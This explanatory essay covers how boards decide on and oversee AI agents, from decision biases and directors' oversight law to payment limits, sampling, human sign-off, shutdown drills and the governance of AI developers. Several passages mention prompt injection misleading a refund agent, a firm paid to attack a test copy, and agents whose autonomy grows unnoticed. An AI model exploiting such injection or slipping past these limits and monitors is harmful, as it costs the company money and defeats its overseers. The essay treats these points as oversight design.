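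Later evidence broadly supports omission bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.14 to 0.77. At that average, a randomly chosen judgement of a harmful action would be harsher than one of an equally harmful inaction about 62% of the time. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame, and some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists a successful 2020 replication with 313 participants. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccine studies show any bias towards inaction.

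Directors may also differ from students because they hold a position of responsibility. Ritov and Baron mention earlier research in which people in such positions had the opposite bias and preferred to act. The meta-analysis found some sign that a person's role matters, but it covered too few studies to be sure. A director whom shareholders appointed to modernise a company might well feel worse about doing nothing than about approving an agent that went wrong.

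### After a machine makes a mistake

Unlike these two biases, algorithm aversion depends on the new option being a machine. It is the tendency to choose a human forecaster or decision-maker over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with about 2,400 people in all. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA applicants had later done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some saw 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants, with a dollar for each prediction that came close.

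In each of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model outperformed human forecasters. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The paper's explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

This reaction can be reasonable, because a program that misreads one invoice may misread every similar one, while a clerk can learn from a single complaint. But participants who had seen both sets of results had evidence that the model performed better. A careful trial could therefore make directors less willing to approve an agent if they see a list of its errors. The clerks' 20 wrong payments probably reached the accounts department one at a time, and the directors may not have heard of any of them.

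Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, note that other researchers have often cited this work as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. In their own six experiments, by contrast, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, whether they were making estimates about an image or predicting which songs would be popular. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

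When a board chooses between clerks and an agent, neither judgement is its own, and in that situation people favoured the algorithm. The head of the accounts department is comparing the agent with her own judgement and that of the people she trained, so she may be more sceptical than the board. Directors are also experienced professionals, but few have much experience of checking invoices. These experiments give no clear reason to expect boards to be hostile to an agent from the start, though they give better reason to expect trouble after its first visible mistake.

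Reviews that pool many experiments also find that whether people prefer AI to a person depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the decision needs to be personal. People tend to favour AI for predicting a product's sales, for example. Paying invoices is a similar task, so directors' attitudes to the agent should depend mainly on how capable they think it is, which good evidence could change. A hospital board considering an agent that decides which patients to treat first should expect more opposition, even if the agent tests well. One weakness of the analysis is that coders, not participants, rated how capable AI would seem in each study,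 and the participants may have judged it differently.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) examined two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, people reacted slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by 0.21 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen reaction to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen reaction to the alternative about 56% of the time. They argue that the resistance varies with context, changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. This is another reason not to rely too heavily on experiments from 2015, when most participants had never used a capable chatbot.

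*In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't change their minds. If a board were evenly divided between the clerks and an algorithm, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula suggests that the split would become 59 to 41 in the clerks' favour just because they were already there.

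*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with more than 4,000 participants, in which many people would not adopt a self-driving car unless it was far safer than human drivers. This was partly because of algorithm aversion and partly because most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes she is safer than 80% of drivers will see a car that merely beats the average driver as a step down. Directors could similarly overrate their own staff, particularly if the company has never counted its clerks' errors.

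Refusing to use algorithms may harm companies, though the evidence is thin. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cite a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer forecasting errors. But the algorithms may not be the reason, because a firm with good data and capable analysts would probably forecast well anyway and would also be more likely to use algorithms.

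### From one person to a board

The experiments described so far tested individuals, mostly students and online volunteers. None put a proposal before a board. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected working in an organisation or group to add to the pressure to keep the status quo, but did not test this.

A group can strengthen a bias or remove it, depending partly on how it decides. If each of nine directors has a 59% chance of preferring the clerks, and they vote independently, a majority will prefer the clerks about 71% of the time, so the vote strengthens a modest individual bias. Among the students, 23% would accept no vaccine deaths. If each director had the same chance of taking such an absolute view of the agent, directors with that view would form a majority less than 4% of the time. But about 90% of such boards would have at least one of them, and on a board that prefers unanimous decisions,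 one may be enough to stop a proposal.

Real directors do not vote independently, because they read the same paper and listen to each other. In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) reviewed experiments comparing groups with individuals and found no general rule about which are more biased. The result depended on the kind of bias, how strong it was in individuals, and how the group reached its decision. So it would be a mistake to apply the 59% directly to a boardroom. Researchers could test boards fairly cheaply by giving real ones the same invoice proposal, presenting the agent as the new system to half the boards and as the existing system to the other half.

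### Routines, respectability and imitation

Organisations can also be slow to change even when nobody in them is biased. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, Hannan and Freeman (1984) argued that customers, investors and courts favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Both require routines that work the same way every day, and such routines are hard to change, so the organisations that survive are often rigid. Hannan and Freeman also argued that changing an organisation's core features temporarily raises its risk of failure, even if the change would eventually help, because the organisation loses some of its reliability.

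This theory supports caution more clearly for some proposals than for others. Hannan and Freeman were mainly concerned with changes to an organisation's core, such as its purpose, lines of authority and basic technology. Replacing the whole accounts department with agents might be a change of that kind, but letting an agent pay invoices under £200 almost certainly would not be. The theory therefore gives little support to a board that is equally wary of both.

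Sometimes an organisation keeps a procedure because it looks proper. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because others expect them, and that these structures help win support whether or not they improve the work. The formal structure can then come to differ from what staff do each day. For example, a supervisor at the household-goods company might sign 200 payments a day without having time to read them. Her signature prevents few mistakes, but an auditor can find it in the file. An agent that makes fewer mistakes but leaves no signature could look less well controlled than the clerks, and a director who has never watched the supervisor work has no way of knowing how few mistakes her signature prevents.

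DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They attributed this to pressure from laws and powerful partners, the shared training of professionals, and imitation. They argued that organisations imitate each other most when they do not understand a technology well or are unsure of their goals. Both conditions are common among boards that discuss AI agents. Even without the expertise to judge an agent's test results, a board can find out what its competitors are doing.

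A board that copies its competitors will avoid agents only while those competitors still use clerks. Once a few well-known companies announce that they are using agents, the board may adopt one before anybody has tested it properly. This could help explain why so many chief executives in BCG's survey thought their boards were rushing AI. Copying is sometimes sensible, since a competitor may have done tests that the company can't afford. But if ten competitors use agents and eight of them merely copied the other two, the board may count ten pieces of evidence when it has only two. Companies are also more likely to announce a new system than to announce that they have stopped using it.

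Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that a crisis often makes organisations more set in their habits. People consider less information, leaders take more control, and the organisation falls back on what it already does well. This helps with a familiar threat but does harm when the situation is new. For example, after a competitor's agent loses money, a board might take all decisions about agents away from managers and insist that clerks handle everything, without checking whether its own agent has the same weakness.

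Whether a threat makes a board more or less willing to approve an agent depends on the organisation's habits. A company that has answered every bad year by automating something may approve the agent faster, and with less debate than usual, when profits fall. Staw and his colleagues drew their theory from earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations. It is hard to test on boards because researchers can rarely observe how the same board would have behaved without the threat.

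### Choosing what is easier to defend

A director may also vote against an agent to protect herself from blame, even though she knows the agent would be better for the company. Researchers call this a defensive decision. It differs from the biases above because she judges the risks correctly.

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019) surveyed 950 managers in public administration for *C. Y. A.* About 80% said that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, meaning that they had put their own interests first to protect themselves. On average, about a quarter of the ten were defensive. The true share could be higher, because some managers may have been reluctant to admit to such decisions. Most company directors face less outside scrutiny than public managers, so they might have less need to protect themselves. City councillors are probably closer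 to the managers in the survey.

Blame can change the decision in the invoice example. Suppose the company has now tested the agent so thoroughly that everybody accepts its true failure rate as 0.05%. In a year's 10,000 invoices, the agent would make five wrong payments and the clerks 20. But suppose directors expect five times as much blame for each failure of the agent as for each failure of the clerks. The agent's five failures would then bring as much blame as 25 failures by the clerks, more than the 20 the clerks would actually make. Directors who want to minimise blame will reject the agent, although they know that the clerks will make 15 more wrong payments a year.

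Directors would favor the agent only if each of its failures brings them less than four times the blame that a clerk's failure does, because the clerks fail four times as often (0.2% of cases against 0.05%). If the blame is five times as great, the agent would have to fail in less than 0.04% of cases to win the directors' votes. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 7,500 cases without a failure, compared with 1,500 to show that the agent is safer than the clerks. A request for "more testing" in a board paper might therefore mean either number, and directors are unlikely to explain that they want the larger one for their own protection.

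Five is an invented number, and it would take experiments to find out how people divide blame after a machine fails. But the law does sometimes treat action and inaction unequally. Ritov and Baron describe how courts held the maker of the Sabin polio vaccine liable for the cases of polio it occasionally caused. Nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine, which was less safe overall because it sometimes failed to prevent the disease. In 1987, the only American maker of a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the vaccine's price for lawsuits. Such a company has a financial reason to avoid causing harm through its own actions, whatever its directors feel. If suppliers would sue over an agent's mistakes but forgive a clerk's, the company's interests justify some of the extra weight given to the agent's failures.

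Fear of blame can also lead directors to favour the agent. Once most competitors use one, directors may expect little criticism if it fails, since they did what everyone else did, but a lot if they reject it and the company falls behind. Suppose each failure of the agent now brings half as much blame as a failure of the clerks. Weighted by blame, an agent that fails in 0.3% of cases scores 0.15, which is lower than the clerks' 0.2. Directors who wanted to protect themselves would approve it, and the company would make 30 wrong payments a year instead of 20.

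## How does a board oversee a system its members cannot inspect?

Directors who fear blame often fear lawsuits too, although courts rarely hold them personally liable for poor oversight. The law still sets a minimum for what a board must do, and a director can meet it without reading any code.

### The legal duty

Many large American companies register in Delaware, so its courts decide many of the leading cases on directors' duties. In a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark, Delaware's Court of Chancery described a duty of oversight, which legally requires directors to see that a reporting and control system exists and to act on what it shows. A board can breach this duty either by making no real effort to set up such a system or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring it. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a judgment from the same court, quotes the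 test with this "or". An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' advice, mistakenly joins the two conditions with "and", which would excuse a board that orders monthly reports on its AI agent and never opens them.

The Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty to safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. The company recalled all its ice cream, closed its factories for months and needed a rescue that greatly diluted its shareholders' stakes, according to another article on Mondaq. Shareholders alleged that the company's food-safety problems had been getting worse before the outbreak, and no record showed that the board had ever discussed them. The directors replied that government inspectors visited regularly. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight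 Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court rejected this defence because nominal compliance with regulations does not show that the board itself had a way to monitor food safety. The household-goods company's directors would have a similar problem if their only evidence about the refund agent were a certificate from its supplier.

In 2021, the Court of Chancery let Boeing's shareholders pursue a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the full board had not discussed it regularly. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million and required a board safety committee, regular safety reports, and at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) also advised boards to document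 their oversight, since shareholders can demand to see the company's records. This is good advice, but minutes that a lawyer wrote with a lawsuit in mind may reveal little about how hard the directors pressed for answers.

The new arrangements did not prevent another accident. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal and closed the plug without an inspection. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. By the time of the accident, the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

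Zurn's reasoning shows why directors seldom lose such cases. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they must first ask the board to bring the claim, or show that the directors could not consider the request impartially. They must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duties, and even gross negligence is not enough. Courts presume good faith and give directors much more freedom over ordinary business risks than over breaches of the law. A warning counts as a "red flag" only if it points to the kind of harm that followed and calls so clearly for action that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Boeing's shareholders offered 95 pages of allegations drawn from routine reports to the board. Zurn worried that treating them all as red flags would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

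That concern is reasonable, because a board that expects every report to become evidence against it will ask for fewer reports. But the resulting standard is so low that a board can satisfy the law while a problem it knows about goes three years without improving. In 2023, Boeing's managers reported that workers' errors in certifying manufacturing steps had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce them had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn considered this a risk that managers were working on and that did not require the board to step in.

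If the refund agent lost £2,400 a day to false claims, that would be an ordinary business risk, and the directors would almost certainly not be liable. The agent's access to customers' card details is more dangerous for the directors, because it might break data-protection law. If security staff reported this in writing and the board did nothing for a year, shareholders would have a much stronger case.

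### Directors' duties in Britain and South Africa

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* compares several common-law countries, including the United Kingdom. It describes the duty to act in the company's best interests as flexible enough to cover AI, although shareholders and others rarely enforce it. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the company's success for its shareholders as a whole, while taking employees and others into account. A British board may therefore consider what happens to the refund clerks when it decides on the agent, but the clerks have almost no way to enforce the duty.

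Under another part of the Act, a court compares a director with a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge expected of someone in her role, plus any special knowledge she actually has. Ignorance does not lower this standard, and a board's one AI specialist may be held to a higher one than her colleagues. In 1999, after a trader's hidden losses had destroyed Barings Bank, an English court ruled that directors may delegate work but must still understand the business well enough to supervise it. Barings' directors had been pleased with profits they could not explain, and a board could easily respond to an AI agent's savings in the same way.

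South Africa's Companies Act of 2008 uses similar words, but one can read them as describing a person with the director's own knowledge and experience, which might be more lenient toward a director who knows little about technology. The Act also gives her an explicit defence, under which she has met her duty if she took reasonably diligent steps to inform herself, had no undisclosed financial interest, and had a rational basis for believing that the decision served the company. She may also rely on employees and outside experts whom she reasonably believes to be competent. A director who read the two-page paper on the refund agent and asked no questions would struggle to show that she was diligent, but she would probably be protected if she had asked about the agent's login and a competent engineer had given her a wrong answer.

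### Owners, limits and reports

Courts leave the design of the reporting system largely to the board. A board can begin by asking for one person to be accountable for the agent. Any director can then call that person and ask what the agent did last week, what it is allowed to do, and who could switch it off tonight. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in financial firms without such a person, the product team can own the model, engineers the infrastructure and compliance staff the policy, so that nobody can work out who authorised an action that a customer disputes.

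The head of customer service is the natural owner of the refund agent because she knows the most about refunds, but she also has the most to lose if it fails. The company could make her responsible for running the agent and have the finance department count the losses.

Even a conscientious owner may not know all the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that one company usually develops a model, others adapt it, and another uses it. A supplier may keep a weakness confidential or not know about it, and some weaknesses appear only once the parts work together. So the owner needs a contract that requires the supplier to report known weaknesses and give notice before changing the model. A lay director can ask to see those terms, though they won't help with weaknesses the supplier hasn't found.

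Written limits are easier to check than most directors probably expect. Suppose the board approves the agent on condition that it never pays more than £50. A director can watch someone request a £51 refund in a test system. She should also ask whether the limit is in the agent's instructions or in the payment system. Joshi and colleagues point out that giving a language model a rule does not guarantee that it will comply, and they recommend that a separate program check each action before it takes effect. They are developing such a program, but the argument doesn't depend on theirs, because a payment system that rejects every amount above £50 will do so even if prompt injection has misled the agent.

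A limit can work as designed and still be the wrong one. A cap of £50 per payment would reduce each £60 false refund in the earlier example to £50, but the thieves could send more requests. The company also needs caps on daily payments and on how often the same customer, card or address can receive money.

The board can use regular reports to judge whether the limits are enough. Boeing's safety committee received scheduled reports, but it also had a rule that news of a serious incident should reach the committee or the board within 24 hours, or as soon as was reasonably practicable. A refund company could easily copy that rule, but deciding what should set off an alert is harder. If the company normally refunds £28,000 a day, the false refunds add less than 9%, so they would not set off an alert set at 10% above the forecast.

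Checking a random sample would work better. If a clerk rechecks 50 of each day's 820 requests, and 40 of the 820 are fraudulent, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one fraudulent request on the first day. At three minutes per file, this takes her two and a half hours a day. She must still recognise the fraud, which she could do here by asking whether a supervisor really had approved the refund. The board's report could then give the number of files she rechecked, the errors she found, and their total value. Directors can understand all three figures and ask why if the number of files falls.

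Reports fail when nobody records the relevant fact. In the door-plug accident, an extreme case, the workers made no record of removing the bolts, so no summary for directors could have mentioned it. An agent's long log is just as useless to directors if nobody reads it.

### Committees, outside assurance and the power to stop

A board committee has more time than the full board to read such reports. A lay director can check whether the committee's written remit names AI agents, how often it has discussed them, and whether it has ever asked management to change something. Mondaq's article on AI suggests giving the job to an existing audit, risk or governance committee and considering whether to require at least one member to have AI experience. For a company with a single refund agent, using an existing committee seems more sensible than creating a new one.

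Boeing's record suggests that a good committee may be better at responding to an accident than at preventing one. The members of Boeing's committee had extensive experience in engineering, aviation or safety. They met within a day of the door-plug accident, and some planned to join an inspection of the factory, which took place within two weeks. We can't know how many accidents the committee had prevented, so one failure is not strong evidence against it. But other directors may stop asking questions because they assume that the committee's members have asked them.

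Outside assurance is a check on management's claims by someone who does not report to the managers being checked. A lay director doesn't need to understand the tests to ask who chose the assessor, which version of the agent was tested, whether that version had the same login as the agent in use, and what the assessor left out. Some assessors examine only documents. Joshi and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes the objective of preventing unauthorised actions but leaves companies to decide how. An assessor could therefore confirm that a company has a well-written policy and a named owner without testing whether the agent can be tricked into making a payment.

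For the refund agent, a better assignment would be to pay a small firm to try to steal from it. The firm could spend two weeks sending false requests to a test copy, then report how many succeeded and what the company would have lost. If the firm stole nothing, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't give the board an error rate, because real thieves may be more patient or inventive. The result would also no longer apply once the supplier changed the model.

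A board can test its power to stop the agent more directly than its other tools. Directors can ask the duty manager, without warning, to switch off a test copy on a Sunday night, and time the shutdown. The drill should include cancelling the agent's login, because closing only the program customers see may leave scheduled payments running.

Even a working stop button can be useless if the company can't keep up with the work once the agent is off. Suppose the company has kept two clerks, who can each decide 75 requests a day. With the agent off, the backlog grows by 670 requests a day and reaches nearly 4,700 within a week. Knowing this, the duty manager may well leave an agent that is behaving suspiciously running until Monday. So the director should also ask who would do the work the morning after the agent is stopped. Keeping a few more clerks would reduce the savings in the board paper,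 which should include that cost.

### Can a person's approval make the system safe?

Lay directors probably find human sign-off the most reassuring safeguard. It requires a person to approve a system's output or action before it takes effect, which keeps someone responsible and resembles the procedure directors already know. Its effectiveness depends on whether that person can tell a good decision from a bad one.

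Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He drew on experiments and field studies in which people followed wrong advice from an algorithm, overrode correct advice, and struggled to tell the two apart. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help. Green also argued that requiring sign-off can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and shifting responsibility from the officials who chose it to the employee who approves its output. He proposed requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before the public reviews the proposal.

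His argument applies less strongly to refunds than to many of the systems he had in mind. A refund clerk can often check the order, the delivery record and the name on the card, while a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend cannot look up the answer. But the clerk can check only if she has time and is still paying attention, and Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in her position will eventually approve what the AI suggests without checking it.

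In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to hurt when the AI was better. So a sign-off rule may make a weak agent safer but a strong one worse. However, a board often doesn't know in advance whether its reviewers or the agent will do better. The experiments also measured average performance, and a company might accept slightly worse decisions overall if its reviewers stopped the few disastrous ones.

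A single reviewer who had to approve all 820 of the refund agent's decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day would have 33 seconds for each. Spending three minutes on each would take 41 hours a day, which would require between five and six full-time reviewers and eliminate much of the saving from the agent.

She would also see very few errors, because at the rate in the engineers' test the agent makes one or two wrong payments a day. She would approve several hundred correct decisions for each one she should reject. Suppose she catches half of the wrong payments but also reverses 1% of the agent's correct decisions. In a year, she would stop about 300 wrong payments and introduce about 3,000 new mistakes. Many of the new mistakes would be refusals that the customer could appeal, which may be better than sending money to a stranger. But the board could not judge that unless someone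 counted both kinds of error.

Defenders of human sign-off can fairly reply that this version is badly designed. Reviewers do better when they have enough time, the right information and real authority. This company could have a supervisor review only the refunds above £100. If those were 5% of the total, she would have about 41 a day, and spending three minutes on each would take about two hours. She should see the customer's original message and the order record, because the agent's summary might repeat a thief's lie as fact. She should also be able to reject a refund without missing a target for files per hour. None of this would stop the £60 false refunds, which would never reach her, so the company would still need the random sample.

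A company can also test whether its reviewers are checking carefully. In its Gold Coin program, Boeing planted debris in aircraft to see whether its inspectors would find it. The refund company could plant 100 wrong decisions in the supervisor's queue over several months and stop the payments on any she approved. If she caught 60, her true catch rate would probably be between about 50% and 70%, at least for errors like the planted ones. This is much better evidence than a signature, and a lay director can understand it without help. Testing doesn't fix anything by itself, though. Boeing's reports to directors still included debris levels above the company's own control limit.

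### Rules written for older systems

Banks have long followed official guidance on checking their statistical models, but Joshi and colleagues report that the latest version excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote. The US Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued that version, SR 26-2, in April 2026. The agencies still hold each bank responsible for governing the excluded systems, so a bank's board has to oversee them without instructions from this guidance.

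The exclusion is defensible. A traditional credit-scoring model always gives the same score for the same facts about a borrower, so a bank can test it on thousands of old loans and expect the result to hold until the model or the borrowers change. An agent may take different steps on similar cases, use tools that other people maintain, and change its behaviour as it works, which Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift". A certificate based on the old tests could give directors false confidence. But a bank would be wrong to stop listing every model in use and having someone independent challenge each one because of a footnote, since both practices would help with agents too.

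European law has a similar difficulty. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when a company starts using it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each firm involved has a distinct role. They find the Act's oversight provisions badly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Most of the Act's duties also apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, and lawmakers have delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A board that waits for these duties will have run its agent for more than a year before they take effect, and they may never apply to a refund agent.

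In Davos on 22 January 2026, Singapore's IMDA released a framework specifically for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) described it as the only formal framework of its kind, though the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners have since published their own advice. The IMDA asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and give users what they need to use it responsibly. It also recommends human approval before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, and regular checks that human oversight still works. These recommendations suit the refund agent well, since the company will rarely recover money from a thief. But the framework is voluntary, and a company could claim to follow it after doing very little.

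Rules about directors' own knowledge are rarer and tend to concern technology in general. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, directors must keep up enough knowledge to assess technology risks, including through regular training. A course on data-centre failures might satisfy that rule without mentioning agents. Mondaq's article warns that directors have no baseline for AI comparable to the one for financial reporting, where American listed companies must have independent audit committees with written charters. The Boeing settlement, which followed two crashes, went further than general training by requiring directors with specific expertise, but it bound only Boeing.

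### How a pilot grows after the vote

Even a well-informed board usually approves the agent as it is on the day of the vote. Joshi and colleagues describe systems in financial firms that began by advising staff and then gained autonomy in small steps, as managers relaxed confirmation requirements and raised the thresholds. Eventually, they write, such a system can act as freely as a high-risk one while its owners still govern it as a cautious pilot, without anyone having decided to give it that much autonomy. They don't measure how often this happens, but it is plausible.

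Suppose the board approves a pilot in January in which the agent suggests refunds and clerks decide. By March, the clerks are accepting 99% of its suggestions, so the head of customer service lets it pay refunds under £20 by itself. In May she raises the limit to £50 to clear a backlog. In July the engineers let it issue store credit as well, using the login it already has. In September the supplier replaces the underlying model. In November, with Christmas orders arriving, she raises the limit to £250. Each change looks modest compared with the last and has a sensible reason. Together, they have turned the system the board approved, which could only suggest refunds, into one that can pay £250 without a clerk's approval, using a model that nobody tested in January.

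The clerks' high acceptance rate was weak evidence for the first of these changes, because it could mean either that the agent was nearly always right or that the clerks had stopped checking. Planting a few errors in February would have helped distinguish the two.

A rule that large changes must return to the board may miss a series of small ones. If managers can approve any change that raises the worst possible daily loss by up to 50%, five such changes can multiply it by about 7.6 without a board vote. The board should measure every change against what it originally approved. It could set a maximum daily loss, a list of permitted actions and an expiry date, after which the agent must stop unless the board renews its approval. Most directors could learn what they need to know from one page comparing the agent's powers in January with its powers today.

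Even when an approval has an expiry date, directors at the end of a long meeting may renew it without thinking. The company could test for this by planting an obvious error in the renewal paper, although few managers would volunteer to do it.

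## How do the boards of AI developers oversee their own models?

The boards of AI developers learn about a new model from their own staff or from outsiders whom the company lets in, because they have no supplier they can require to report known weaknesses, as a retailer buying an AI agent would. They also have to oversee a model long before any customer uses it, since it can do damage during testing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the best-documented arrangements, largely because two state attorneys general negotiated over them.

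### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a business. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most work) benefits all of humanity.

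This is stricter than a company director's usual duty, which allows the director to weigh a month's lost sales against a safety worry. The stricter duty may be hard to enforce, though. According to a summary published with *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, no Delaware public benefit corporation has been held liable for failing to serve its public mission.

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases models. Under the memorandum, a contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee has the formal power to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers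 and campaigners who opposed the restructuring.

The committee has far more expertise than most boards. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI reorganised it in 2024, its members were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, Sony's former general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined in September 2026.

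Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more data had delayed a model in practice, and nobody had objected. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers bring it. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, and managers have little reason to resist a delay of a few days.

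The committee's expertise is stronger than its independence. Until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other directors were largely overseeing themselves. The agreements with both states required a second such director within a year, a condition that also appears in the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano appears to meet it. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Still, two directors cannot outvote the others, who all sit on both boards. Those directors must take annual training on their separate duties, taught partly by the company's own chief compliance officer.

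### What the chair is entitled to see

The memorandum lets Kolter attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information the company regularly shares with that board, and anything more it shares with the board about AI safety and security. This information depends on what managers choose to tell the board. If they leave a warning out of the board's papers, Kolter can miss it even if he receives everything he is entitled to.

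Another clause, which could help more, requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this clause to get a few engineers of its own, who would read test logs and not report to management.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The report also quotes testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners take this as a sign that the Foundation neglects its oversight role. That may be too harsh, since Taylor was answering a question about whether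 the non-profit had staff for safety research. But a committee of part-time directors without staff would have to rely on the managers it oversees for nearly all its information.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic planned for the trust to eventually elect a majority. Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he joined the US government.

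The trust's main power is to elect directors. It can choose people who take safety seriously, but they must then get the facts from Anthropic's managers, as directors do elsewhere. OpenAI's committee can stop a particular release, but Anthropic has not described any such power for its trustees. Anthropic has also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company against foolish trustees, but it could make the trustees reluctant to do anything that would unite the shareholders against them.

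Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed companies with no charity or trust above them, and their founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of its votes, so a director who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade him, and he has the votes to replace her. Both boards have audit committees that deal with risk. Both companies have also published frameworks for testing their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, but executives make most of the decisions under those frameworks. Meta also has an Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts rather than AI models.

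### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used a much larger power than delaying a release when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. Four of the six directors, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, made the decision. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees, eventually including Sutskever, then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

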